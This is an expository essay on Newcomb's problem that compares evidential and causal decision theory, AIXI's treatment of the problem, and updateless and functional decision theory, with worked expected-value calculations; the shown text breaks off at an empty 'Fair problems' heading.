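# Optimal policies, embedded agents and the question Newcomb's problem asks

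## Newcomb's problem and three questions about it

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when outcomes are uncertain. A person must take either one box or two, after someone else has predicted the choice and set the boxes' contents accordingly. The physicist William Newcomb devised it in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print, in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). Philosophers have disagreed about the answer ever since. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a 2009 survey with 931 responses, in which 31.4% favoured taking both boxes, 21.3% favoured taking one, and nearly half favoured neither.

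Some of this disagreement is about the answer to a shared question, but some may arise because people are answering different questions. A reader of the story might ask what kind of chooser it is best to be, what to do once the boxes are on the table, or what a chooser of a known kind will do.

### The boxes and the predictor

Neal (2026) sets out the rules of Newcomb's problem in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. A participant walks into a facility, where a predictor examines her and perhaps looks into her history. The predictor then forecasts whether she will take one box or two. It puts $1,000 in a transparent box whatever the forecast. It puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box if it expects her to take only that box, and leaves the opaque box empty if it expects her to take both. Nobody can change the contents afterwards.

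The participant then goes into another room, where she has pencil and paper and plenty of time to decide. She knows the rules but not the forecast. She takes either the opaque box alone or both boxes, keeps the money inside, and never plays again. She cares only about money, and each extra dollar is worth as much to her as the last.

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
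|---|---|---|
| She takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column, the bottom figure is $1,000 more than the top one, which is the basis of Nozick's dominance argument for taking both boxes. But a good predictor makes the top-right and bottom-left outcomes rare, so most people who take one box leave with $1,000,000 and most people who take both leave with $1,000.

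Neal writes R for the probability that the predictor forecasts correctly, and he requires R to be the same for people who take one box as for people who take two. Without that requirement, a predictor could have a high R with no ability to tell one person from another. If 90% of people take both boxes, for example, a predictor who forecast "both" for everyone would be right 90% of the time.

Neal adds the condition that, given the participant's choice, nothing else she knows about herself should change how likely she thinks it is that the forecast was correct. He shows what goes wrong otherwise with a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger, in which an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. A contestant who is one, and who knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, can work out that the opaque box is empty before she chooses.

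Nozick wanted a predictor who is almost certain to be correct, and presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the accuracy were only 60%. Neal thinks Nozick misjudged what people would do. Many later writers use 90% or 95%, and the calculations below give some reason to think that extreme accuracy matters less than Nozick supposed.

### Actions, policies and environments

Everitt and colleagues describe decision-making as a repeated exchange. The agent picks an *action*, such as taking one box, and then receives an *observation* (their word is "percept"), such as the sight of a million dollars. The *history* is the record of all actions and observations so far. The *environment* is whatever the agent interacts with, here the facility, the predictor and the boxes. A mathematical description of an environment gives the probability of each possible next observation after any history and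 action.

A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every history, or a probability for each action if the rule allows for chance. Philosophers more often use the word *disposition*, which can mean the same thing.

In the standard problem, the participant makes one choice and learns nothing about the forecast beforehand. A policy that does not involve chance is then little more than an action, either taking one box or taking both. A policy differs from an action once she can see something relevant before choosing. If both boxes are transparent, for example, her policy must include a response to a full box and a response to an empty one. This makes four policies possible, and she will only ever use half of whichever one she has. A policy could also be to take one box with probability 0.8. Nozick excluded this by stipulating that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who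 randomises, a restriction that Neal finds unmotivated.

Many models of ideal agents, including Marcus Hutter's AIXI, assume that the environment can access the agent only through its actions. Everitt and colleagues call such models dualistic. The assumption holds for a program playing chess but fails for Newcomb's problem, because the predictor reacts to facts about the participant before she has acted. Everitt and colleagues therefore add a *hidden state*, which consists of facts that the agent cannot access when it decides and that may influence both its action and what it then observes. In Newcomb's problem, the hidden state includes whatever the predictor detected in the participant, along with the contents of the opaque box.

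### The evidential and causal calculations

Two rules for choosing an act dominate the literature. Both multiply the value of each possible outcome by a probability and add up the results, but they use different probabilities. Let *s* stand for a possible state of the opaque box (full or empty), *a* for an act, and u(a, s) for the money that act *a* yields in state *s*.

*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act on which, taken as evidence, the expected outcome is best:

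V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s), summed over the states s

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence:

U(a) = Σ P(s) × u(a, s), summed over the same states

The evidential and causal formulas differ only in that the first uses P(s | a), the probability of the state given the act, and the second uses P(s), the probability of the state alone. Everitt and colleagues derive the causal formula from Judea Pearl's mathematics of intervention, which treats an act as if it came from outside and ignores everything that normally leads up to it. In an older approach, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Robert Stalnaker proposed using the probability that *if* the participant were to take one box, the forecast would have been one box. Because the forecast came earlier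 and her act has no effect on it, this is the probability that the predictor forecast one box. In another older approach, David Lewis averaged over hypotheses about what does and does not depend causally on the agent's act. These versions agree for Newcomb's problem.

In EDT's evidential formula, the opaque box is full with probability R if she takes one box and 1 − R if she takes both.

- One box: R × 1,000,000 + (1 − R) × 0 = R × 1,000,000
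- Both boxes: (1 − R) × 1,001,000 + R × 1,000 = (1 − R) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking one box is better when R × 1,000,000 exceeds (1 − R) × 1,000,000 + 1,000. This simplifies to 2,000,000 × R > 1,001,000, so the threshold is R = 0.5005, at which each act is worth $500,500. The advantage of taking one box grows quickly above that threshold. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of 95% accuracy, where taking one box is worth $950,000 and taking both is worth $51,000. The threshold is so close to 0.5 because the large prize is a thousand times the small one. If it were only ten times as large, as in some versions, the threshold would be 0.55.

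For CDT, let q be the participant's credence, or degree of confidence, that the opaque box is full.

- One box: q × 1,000,000
- Both boxes: q × 1,001,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000 = q × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever q is, and R does not appear. The result depends on using the same q in both lines. If q rose when she considered taking one box and fell when she considered taking both, the calculation would become the evidential one. A causal decision theorist keeps q fixed because her act cannot affect the contents. An evidential decision theorist replies that the act is evidence about the contents even if it does not affect them. Everitt and colleagues point out that the structure needed for this dispute is fairly common, since it requires a state that is more or less likely given the act but not caused by it.

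### One participant, three questions

Suppose the predictor, whose accuracy is 0.9, examines a participant called Helen at noon and fills the boxes at one o'clock. At two, she sits down to think.

The *policy question* is which policy would score best, judged from outside the problem or before it begins. At eleven in the morning, for example, we could compare a Helen who is going to take one box with a Helen who is going to take both. The first can expect $900,000 and the second $101,000. EDT gives the same figures at this accuracy, but a causal decision theorist can accept them too, because at eleven a change in Helen's policy could still change what the predictor finds at noon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that, on a causal view, it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, although taking one box is itself irrational.

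The *act question* is which act is rational for an agent already in the problem, given what is by then fixed. This is Helen's situation at two o'clock, when the opaque box is either full or empty. EDT and CDT, in the forms above, give rival answers. EDT's answer is easy to confuse with an answer to the policy question, because the two calculations give the same numbers. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, describes an undergraduate class in which few of the students who favoured one box were reasoning as EDT requires. They were comparing policies, arguing that committing to one box would make it likely that the million goes in. After some discussion, many of them agreed that their reasoning would also support taking one box when both boxes are transparent. EDT recommends taking both in that case, because Helen can see the contents and her choice gives her no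 further news of them. One of the main points in dispute is whether comparing policies also settles what Helen should do at two o'clock.

The *behaviour question* is what an agent with a given program will do in the problem, and what it means to say that it could have done something else. Suppose that Helen accepts CDT and reliably acts on it. Then she will take both boxes, and nine times in ten a person like her will leave with $1,000. This forecast contains no advice. The predictor needs this kind of knowledge, but doesn't need an opinion about which choice is rational. Neal observes that if every participant were perfectly rational, they would all choose alike and predicting their choices would be trivial. Much of a real predictor's skill would presumably lie in working out which decision method, sound or unsound, each person will use.

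The other half of the behaviour question is harder to pin down. If Helen's way of thinking guarantees that she takes both boxes, it is unclear what situation "if she had taken one" describes. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) raise this difficulty in *Embedded Agency* with an imaginary agent named Emmy, who is part of the environment she is trying to improve. Her choice is also part of that environment, and she makes only one, so it is hard to say what it means for her to pick an action that is better than the rest. The difficulty even affects the evidential formula, which uses P(s | a), the probability of *s* and *a* together divided by the probability of *a*. If Helen is certain that she will not do *a*, this is zero divided by zero. Everitt and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring the agent's model to give every action a nonzero probability.

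In *Embedded vs. External Decision Problems*, Chris Leong considers an agent that runs updateless decision theory, which means it follows the policy that looks best from the prior, before it takes any observation into account. This agent always takes one box, so Leong suggests that it makes little sense to ask what it would have scored with two. A commenter replied that the point applies equally to an agent whose code makes it take both boxes, because that agent could, in the same sense, never have taken one.

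The policy question and the act question are about what is best, and the behaviour question is about what happens. People often use "What does the agent do?" for both the act question and the behaviour question. Someone who asks what a CDT agent does in Newcomb's problem may want to know which act is best by the standard of CDT, or what a machine built to run CDT would do. "It takes both boxes" answers either question, so the ambiguity goes unnoticed. But the answers differ if Helen accepts CDT, loses her nerve at the last moment and takes only the opaque box, where the predictor has put a million dollars after seeing at noon how nervous she was. The best act by the standard of CDT is still to take both boxes.

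Cole Wyeth draws a related distinction in *What makes a theory of intelligence useful*. "Action theory" is about choosing the best action, "policy theory" is about choosing the best policy when the environment may read that policy directly, and "agent theory" is about the best way to physically build an agent, given limited computing power. Agent theory and the behaviour question are both about an agent made of the same stuff as the world around it. But Wyeth is still looking for the best design, and one can ask what Helen will do without ranking her against other designs.

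Four views of Newcomb's problem give these questions different weight. On the first, the problem asks which policy would score best when the predictor is part of the environment. Many philosophers, including both causal and evidential decision theorists, think it asks which act is rational after the predictor has finished. Some researchers on embedded agents see it as a puzzle about how an agent inside its environment can reason about its own action when other things there can predict that action. On the fourth view, the usual story is incomplete, so the right answer depends on details such as how the predictor works and when the agent gets to choose.

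## Finding the best policy for a class of environments: Solomonoff induction and AIXI

A policy earns different rewards in different environments, so to find the best policy we have to specify which environments it might meet and how much each should count. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a very general way to do this. It considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives shorter programs more weight, and selects the policy with the highest weighted average reward. The weights come from Ray Solomonoff's older theory of prediction, in which the predictor observes without acting.

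### Predicting a sequence with every program

Suppose we have seen the string 010101 and want to predict the next symbol. One program that fits this string repeats 01 forever. Another prints 010101 and then only 1s. There are infinitely many more. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) explains Solomonoff's solution, which is to keep every program that fits and give shorter programs more weight.

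To get the weights, imagine a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and feed it the results of fair coin tosses in place of a program. The chance that the tosses spell out one particular program of ℓ bits is 2^(−ℓ), because every toss has to come out right. The *universal prior* probability of a string x, written ξ(x), is the chance that the machine's output begins with x:

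ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x

Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so simpler explanations count for more, as Occam's razor recommends. To predict a symbol b after x, we divide:

ξ(b | x) = ξ(xb) / ξ(x)

This amounts to discarding every program that has printed a wrong symbol and keeping the relative weights of the rest unchanged. If the program that repeats 01 were 10 bits long, the one that switches to 1s were 15, and no others matched the symbols so far, the first would have 32 times the weight of the second. The probability that the next symbol is 0 would be 32/33, or about 97%.

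If some program of K bits prints the true sequence, that program alone keeps ξ(x) at or above 2^(−K). Each time the method gives the correct next symbol a probability of one half or less, ξ(x) falls by at least half, so this can happen at most K times, however long the sequence runs. Solomonoff proved a similar result for sequences with an element of chance. The squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities have a finite expected sum, even over an infinite sequence, so the predictions converge on the true probabilities. The source of the sequence has to be computable, but nobody needs to know what it is. However, no program can calculate ξ exactly; it can only approach ξ from below.

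### From prediction to action

An agent's actions affect what it sees next, so Hutter adds them to the model. He describes the agent and the environment as two machines that share a pair of tapes. At each step the agent writes an action on one tape, and the environment reads it and writes its response on the other. The response, which writers on AIXI call a *percept*, contains an observation and a number, the *reward*. The agent's goal is to maximize the sum of its rewards up to some final step m.

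An environment program q can use all the actions up to the present, but none that come later. The universal prior becomes a mixture of such programs:

ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over the programs q that return the percepts e₁…eₘ when given the actions a₁…aₘ

The mixture predicts what is to the left of the double bar, given what is to the right. It assigns probabilities to percepts but not to actions. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI as the optimal policy in this mixture environment.

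The value of a policy π is its average reward over the environments:

V(π) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × (total reward of π in q), summed over all q

*Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) describes the same procedure for any list of policies and any class of environments. We work out what each policy would earn in each environment, average each policy's results using the weights, and choose the policy with the highest average.

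Suppose a machine has a red button and a green button. In one possible environment, each press of the red button gives a reward of 1 and the green button gives nothing. In the other, the rewards are swapped. The program for the second environment is one bit longer than the program for the first, so the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. An agent with only one press should choose red, which has an expected reward of 2/3. With ten presses, always choosing red has an expected reward of 6.67. A better policy is to press red once and switch to green if red gives no reward. That earns 10 in the first environment and 9 in the second, for a weighted average of 9.67.

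AIXI finds the best policy by working out each action as it comes. At step k it takes the action given by

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(eₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)

where the symbol in brackets after each "max" or "Σ" is the one that varies, and "arg max" means the action that achieves the maximum. The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last term is the combined weight of the programs that would return those percepts in response to those actions. Programs that got an earlier percept wrong drop out. Multiplying by the future rewards and summing over the last percept gives a value for each possible final action, and the last "max" picks the best one. The same two steps then repeat for the action before it, and so on back to the present.

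As the button example suggests, AIXI explores without a separate instruction. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that AIXI tries something new only when the information is likely to raise its later rewards, and stops exploring once it is sufficiently certain.

### What "optimal" means here

AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other policy has a higher expected reward under the universal prior. As Genewein and colleagues stress, this does not mean that it gets the highest reward in each environment. No policy could collect all ten payments in both versions of the button machine, because it has to make the first press before it knows which version it faces. A wrong first press loses only one payment there, but it could lose all ten if it determined the later rewards too. Hutter states that no universal agent can, in general, get close to the best achievable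 average reward in every environment.

He also shows that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This is a weak requirement. With a single press of the button machine, red and green are both Pareto optimal.

So the result depends on the class of environments and on the weights. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) notes that agents of this type typically do well only if the true environment is in their class. On the weights, *AIXIjs* (2017) includes a theorem that for any computable policy, some universal prior makes the policy's action the only optimal one at every point the policy can reach, as long as the reward still expected from the policy exceeds some small amount fixed in advance. The theorem covers both a policy of taking one box and a policy of taking two, since both are computable. There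 is therefore no definite best policy until someone has chosen the weights, and the general preference for short programs leaves much of that choice open.

### Newcomb's problem with actions as inputs

Suppose an agent using AIXI's method will play Newcomb's problem once, and only three hypotheses still have any weight. Hypothesis T is that the opaque box will be full if the agent takes only that box and empty if it takes both. F is that the opaque box is already full, and E is that it is already empty.

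| Hypothesis | One box pays | Two boxes pay |
|---|---|---|
| T: the reward tracks the act | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| F: the box is already full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| E: the box is already empty | $0 | $1,000 |

Let t, f and e be the weights on these hypotheses, adding up to 1.

- One box: 1,000,000 × t + 1,000,000 × f
- Both boxes: 1,000 × t + 1,001,000 × f + 1,000 × e = 1,000 + 1,000,000 × f

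The terms with f cancel when we compare the two lines. The agent therefore takes one box exactly when 1,000,000 × t exceeds 1,000, which means t is greater than 0.001. How the remaining weight divides between a full box and an empty one doesn't matter.

Both lines use the same three weights because actions are inputs. AIXI's mixture assigns no probabilities to actions, so it can't treat an action as evidence about which program is running and change the weights accordingly, as EDT would. The calculation has the same form as David Lewis's version of CDT, which averages over hypotheses about what depends on the act. If t is zero, it gives the usual causal answer, which is to take both boxes. But a causal decision theorist who gave T a weight of 0.01 would take one box.

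An imperfect predictor raises the threshold. If the contents match the act with probability R under T, the agent takes one box when t exceeds 0.001 / (2R − 1), which is 0.00125 for R = 0.9. At R = 0.5005, where EDT is indifferent, t would have to exceed 1, which is impossible.

T fits the record of payouts very well but gets the order of events wrong. In the story, the opaque box's contents are fixed an hour before the choice, whereas under T they depend on an input that arrives with the choice. AIXI tests a program only by the percepts it outputs, and the inside of the opaque box is not part of any percept until the box is open. A program can therefore leave the contents undecided until it receives the action and still match everything the agent has seen.

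But the agent may also have seen someone close the lid at one o'clock, or heard the rules explained. A program that reproduces these percepts, follows ordinary physics everywhere else and then makes this one box depend on a later action will probably need some extra code. In a single round, a little extra code can change the agent's choice. If T has only one rival and is nine bits longer than it, T's weight is 1/513, or about 0.0019, and the agent takes one box. If T is ten bits longer, its weight is 1/1,025, just below the threshold, and the agent takes both. Program lengths also depend on which universal machine we use to define them. Hutter treats this as a minor matter, and over a long life the evidence should outweigh it. Genewein and colleagues suspect that it may matter in practice, and it could settle the choice when Newcomb's problem is played only once.

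### The dispute about a single round

Contributors to an online forum have argued at length over what AIXI would do in Newcomb's problem. In terms of the example above, they disagreed about the size of t.

One contributor argued that AIXI would take both boxes and leave with $1,000. Anyone facing Newcomb's problem has strong evidence that the contents of the opaque box are already fixed, he said, and it would be unfair to withhold that evidence from AIXI. Programs in which the box is already full or already empty describe this evidence simply. A program that ties the contents to AIXI's next action needs something like magic, or a fact that the predictor can observe but AIXI cannot. AIXI could also follow the predictor's reasoning, so it would be fairly sure that the box was empty.

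His opponents replied that AIXI's formula allows such programs, because the environment program can read the agent's actions from a tape and use them to decide what is in the box. One opponent proposed a program that guesses the agent's action, fills the box to match, and runs for ever without output if the guess is wrong. A program that returns no percept adds nothing to the value of an action, so a pair of these programs, one for each guess, would affect the sum much as T does. The same opponent argued that if AIXI doesn't expect its reward to match its action, it has not yet had enough evidence that it is in Newcomb's problem.

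That last argument is circular. A causal decision theorist can be sure that the predictor is nearly always right and still expect nothing to depend on what she does next.

The two sides came closest to a test when the first contributor suggested letting AIXI watch the predictor correctly forecast the choices of a thousand other players before its own turn. An opponent answered that if the players' choices were irregular, a program that listed the choices and forecasts separately would need about a thousand more bits than one that linked them. The first contributor agreed, but said that the link would be a common cause, some feature of each player that produced both the choice and the forecast. This seems to be the stronger point, because the other players' choices reach AIXI as percepts, while its own choice is an input to the program. A program can therefore link the forecasts to the choices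 for all thousand players without linking the contents of AIXI's box to AIXI's action. Adding that second link would make the program longer without helping it account for the record.

The amount of extra code T needs is a guess. The opponent thought T needed fewer than a hundred extra bits, and that AIXI could easily gather a few hundred bits of evidence. But if T needs a hundred extra bits, its weight starts near 2^(−100), and watching other people doesn't raise it. AIXI would then take both boxes in a single round. It would take one box only if T were barely longer than its rivals, or if AIXI had already seen payouts from its own choices.

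### What repeated play would teach it

Several contributors thought that AIXI would soon learn to take one box if it played repeatedly. Suppose its choices vary in no simple pattern and the contents match them each time. A program in which the contents don't depend on the action would have to list the contents, using as much as one extra bit per round, while T needs no extra bits. About a hundred such rounds would offset a hundred-bit disadvantage for T.

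If AIXI always takes both boxes, though, it always finds the opaque box empty, and "the box is always empty" predicts this as well as T does. AIXI has to try one box to tell the two hypotheses apart. Suppose these are the only hypotheses and there are N rounds to play. Trying one box costs $1,000 if the box is always empty. If T is true, AIXI gains $999,000 in that round and every later one. Starting with one box is worthwhile when the weight on T exceeds 1 / (999 × N + 1). For a single round this is the 0.001 found above, and for a thousand rounds it is about one in a million. If T is a hundred bits behind, AIXI would need more than 10^27 rounds left for the experiment to be worthwhile. One of the forum's contributors suspected that an agent firmly convinced that the contents were fixed could take a very long time to try one box.

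Others objected that the repeated game is a different problem, since the agent's choices in early rounds can affect later forecasts. A causal decision theorist might take one box for that reason alone. AIXI would learn from the payouts only that taking one box pays better, not whether the money depends on its action or on its program.

### Why the model has no place for a predictor who reads the agent

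In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating him. Hutter builds this dualistic separation into his two machines by giving each a private work tape that the other cannot read.

Hutter's model can't represent a predictor who reads whichever program the agent has, because the environment would need that program as an input and the model supplies only actions. If someone had given the agent a different program before noon, such a predictor would have made a different forecast. An environment program might contain an exact copy of some computable agent, run the copy, and fill the box accordingly. But when we calculate how another policy would do in that environment, we replace the agent and leave the environment unchanged,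 including the copy. The forecast and the contents of the box are therefore the same for every policy we compare, and taking two boxes pays $1,000 more.

Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI can't consider itself or another AIXI as part of the world, because every environment in its class is computable and AIXI is not. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to agents that predict their own actions along with everything else.

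Everitt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from Leonard Savage's decision theory, which starts from a probability distribution over outcomes for each act. It is usually clear what these distributions should be in a dualistic problem, but not in Newcomb's problem, where EDT and CDT give different ones. In the example above, the choice between T and the fixed-box hypotheses replaces that disagreement.

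The separation also affects the sense in which AIXI can be a "best policy". Hutter shows that, for an agent with a fixed lifetime, the policy that is best at the start also picks the best action at every later step, so the policy question and the act question always have the same answer in his model. If Newcomb's boxes are transparent, a predictor who reads programs could fill the box only for agents who would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. In AIXI's model, what the agent sees now can depend on its past actions but not on what its policy would have it do next. AIXI may see a full box, but it has no hypothesis in which the box is full because of the policy it is following.

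## The view that Newcomb's problem asks for the best policy

Unlike AIXI's environments, which respond to actions, the predictor in Newcomb's problem responds to how the participant is going to choose. On one view, this makes her payoff a function of her policy, and the sensible task is to find the policy with the highest payoff. Several philosophers have defended versions of this view since the 1980s, and AI researchers have turned it into decision procedures.

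### The payoff as a function of the policy

Let π be Helen's policy, which is either to take one box or to take both. The predictor examines her at noon and fills the boxes at one o'clock, so the state *s* of the opaque box depends on π. Her expected payoff is

V(π) = Σ P(s | π) × u(π, s), summed over the states s

where P(s | π) is the chance that the predictor leaves the box in state *s* for someone with policy π, and u(π, s) is the money she then takes home. With R = 0.99, the values are:

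- One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000

The dominance argument for taking both boxes compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000, assuming the box is full either way. Someone who thinks in terms of policies replies that Helen can't keep the policy of taking one box and then take both. If she takes both at two o'clock, that was her policy at noon, and the predictor probably noticed. Switching from one box to both therefore changes π and lowers her expected payoff by $979,000.

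Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has advised looking first at which agents leave with the money, then developing a theory of what they have in common, and only then deciding which choices to call reasonable. He also pointed out that an AI that followed CDT and expected to face Newcomb's problem would, if it could, rewrite its own program to take one box. Causal decision theorists can accept this and still dispute whether the winnings show that taking one box is rational.

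### The plan one would have bound oneself to

The philosopher David Gauthier proposed in 1986 that a disposition for making decisions is rational if its holder can expect to do at least as well with it as with any other. He thought that acting on a rational disposition was also rational. Preston Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018) restates this as the rule that if the best plan at some earlier time includes a later act, the agent should perform that act when the time comes.

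The rule doesn't determine what Helen should do until someone specifies which earlier time to use. Her best plan at eleven in the morning is to take one box, but at half past one, when the boxes have already been filled, a causal calculation favours a plan to take both.

Edward McClennen's theory of "resolute choice" (1990) takes the earlier time to be when the agent actually made a resolution. If Helen hears about the experiment at eleven and resolves to take one box, she should take one box at two, because that was the best plan when she made her resolution. But Greene notes that in the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the participant doesn't learn of the prediction until someone offers her the boxes. She has had no chance to make a resolution, so McClennen's theory recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does.

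Christopher Meacham's theory needs no actual resolution. Some defenders of standard decision theory had argued that a decision rule isn't at fault if it leads agents to disaster only when they cannot bind themselves in advance. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects this defence. In his "cohesive decision theory", an agent should act as she would have bound herself to act, judged by her *initial credences*, roughly her degrees of confidence before she had any evidence. Writing CS for a *comprehensive strategy*, which gives an act for every decision problem, the quantity to maximise is

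CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × u(w), summed over the possible worlds w

where ic(w : CS) is her initial credence in world *w* on the supposition that she follows CS. Meacham leaves open whether this supposition is causal or evidential.

Greene finds a difficulty with either choice. On the evidential reading, the theory recommends taking one box, but it gives the wrong answer in the *smoking lesion problem*, where a lesion causes both a liking for smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. The evidential reading recommends not smoking, because not smoking is a sign of good health. But it does nothing to protect health, so Greene thinks that someone who enjoys smoking should smoke.

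The causal reading gives the right answer in the smoking case but has trouble with Newcomb's problem. A strategy can affect the forecast only if the forecast hasn't been made yet, and an agent with no evidence doesn't know what time it is, so she doesn't know whether it has. Let c be her initial credence that it hasn't. With a nearly perfect predictor, taking one box is better only if c × 1,000,000 exceeds 1,000, so c has to be above 0.001. AIXI had the same threshold in a single round. Greene doubts that an agent with no evidence could have a definite value for c.

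### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai introduced updateless decision theory (UDT) in an online post, *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). He asks the reader to take the position of a decision program, S. Its input X contains all its memories and sensory data, and it has to return an output Y. The world is also a program, which runs S as one of its parts and may run it in several places. Newcomb's problem could be a program with four steps:

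1. The predictor works out, with 99% accuracy, what S returns on the input "choose".
2. It puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the result is "one box".
3. Helen's brain runs S on the input "choose", and she carries out the result.
4. She receives whatever is in the boxes she has taken.

The predictor's calculation and Helen's brain both use S. Since S always returns the same result for the same input, choosing its output affects both.

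McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formal version of the procedure. The agent has a list of world programs that it cares about, and a utility U(E) for every way E in which those programs might run. When it receives an input X, it does the following:

1. It considers each possible output Y.
2. It estimates the probability M(X, Y, E) that the programs would run in way E if it returned Y on input X.
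3. It calculates EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E), summed over E.
4. It returns the output with the highest total.

Dai calls M a "mathematical intuition" and leaves open how it works. In Newcomb's problem, M should give a 99% chance of a full box if S returns "one box" and a 1% chance if S returns "both", so the totals are again $990,000 and $11,000.

The procedure is "updateless" because the agent never uses X to reduce the weight of any world program. One of Dai's examples is *counterfactual mugging*, in which someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, he asks the agent for $100. On tails, he gives the agent $10,000 if he predicts that it would have paid on heads. Before the toss, the expected value of paying is 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, and the expected value of refusing is zero. An agent that updates on seeing heads gives the tails case no weight, so it refuses. The UDT agent pays because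 it still gives weight to the tails case, where receiving the $10,000 depends on what S returns on heads.

A UDT agent can still learn. In another of Dai's examples, it has to predict the colours of balls drawn from an urn containing five red and five white. The best rule for turning past draws into predictions gives red a probability of 1/2 at first, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two, which are the same answers ordinary updating would give.

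Dai later revised the procedure because copies of an agent using it could fail to coordinate. Suppose someone copies the agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each has to choose A or B without talking to the other, and each gets $10 if their choices differ. Under the original procedure, copy 1 considers only what to return on the input "1". If it has no idea what the procedure would return on the input "2", A and B look equally good, and the copies may make the same choice.

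In the revised version, UDT1.1, the agent puts its input aside and considers every possible mapping *f* from inputs to outputs. It calculates

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E), summed over E

and then looks up what the best mapping gives for the input it received. "A for copy 1 and B for copy 2" is one of the best mappings. The opposite assignment is equally good, so the copies also need to break ties in the same way. A mapping from inputs to outputs is a policy, so UDT1.1 amounts to answering the policy question and then doing what the answer prescribes.

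### Functional decision theory

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) starts with two working calculators on opposite sides of the world. Both will show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. To imagine one correctly showing a different answer, we have to imagine that the sum itself is different, and then the other display changes too. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation *subjunctive dependence*. They think Helen's choice and a good forecast of it are related in the same way, because both depend on the output of her way of deciding.

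An agent using functional decision theory (FDT) proceeds as follows:

1. It models the situation with a set of probabilities and a graph of what depends on what. The graph includes a node F(x) for the output of its own decision function, given its observations *x*.
2. For each act *a*, it imagines setting F(x) to *a*.
3. It recalculates whatever depends on that node, including its own act and any prediction of it, and leaves the rest alone.
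4. It performs the act with the highest expected utility.

The difference from CDT is easiest to see in the formulas:

- CDT: choose *a* to maximise E[utility | do(act = a), x]
- FDT: choose *a* to maximise E[utility | do(F(x) = a)]

Here "do" means setting a node by intervention. A CDT agent sets its physical act, which has no effect on the forecast, whereas an FDT agent sets F(x), which also changes the forecast. The FDT agent therefore calculates an expected payoff of $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. A CDT agent also updates its probabilities on the observations *x*, while an FDT agent uses *x* only to identify which node to set.

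FDT recommends smoking in the lesion problem, because the lesion doesn't depend on the output of anyone's decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares support this distinction between predictors and lesions by asking what a causal decision theorist would commit to in advance. If she could bind herself to take one box before the predictor makes its forecast, she would do so at once. But she would refuse to bind herself not to smoke, even before any cancer had spread, because she would lose the pleasure of smoking without improving her health.

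*Cheating Death in Damascus* describes FDT as a generalisation of UDT, but UDT1.1 evaluates whole policies, while the formula for FDT evaluates acts given one set of observations. Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version that evaluates policies, and that the choice matters only in problems with several agents, such as the one with the two copies.

UDT and FDT also differ in how they model a different output. UDT uses M, which assigns probabilities given an output, much as EDT assigns them given an act. FDT alters a graph, as CDT does, and someone has to supply that graph. Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* proposes a third approach, which keeps CDT's causal graph but has the agent choose a policy and ignore certain observations when evaluating it.

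Both UDT and FDT are incomplete here. If Helen's decision function returns "one box", it does so as a matter of mathematics, and supposing that it returns "both" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is 3159. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for working out what else would then be different. They considered having the agent imagine that it used another decision function, which involves no mathematical falsehood. But the predictor forecasts the output of the function that the agent really uses, so the agent would still need to know how the forecast would change if that function returned a different output.

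UDT and FDT both tell Helen what to do at two o'clock, so their supporters need a reason to think that the best policy settles the act question. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as if one had. Real commitments take foresight and may cost money, and Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason for an agent to need them if it can act as it would have committed to act. Some causal decision theorists agree that Helen should bind herself at eleven but deny that she should take one box at two if she hasn't.

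### Fair problems

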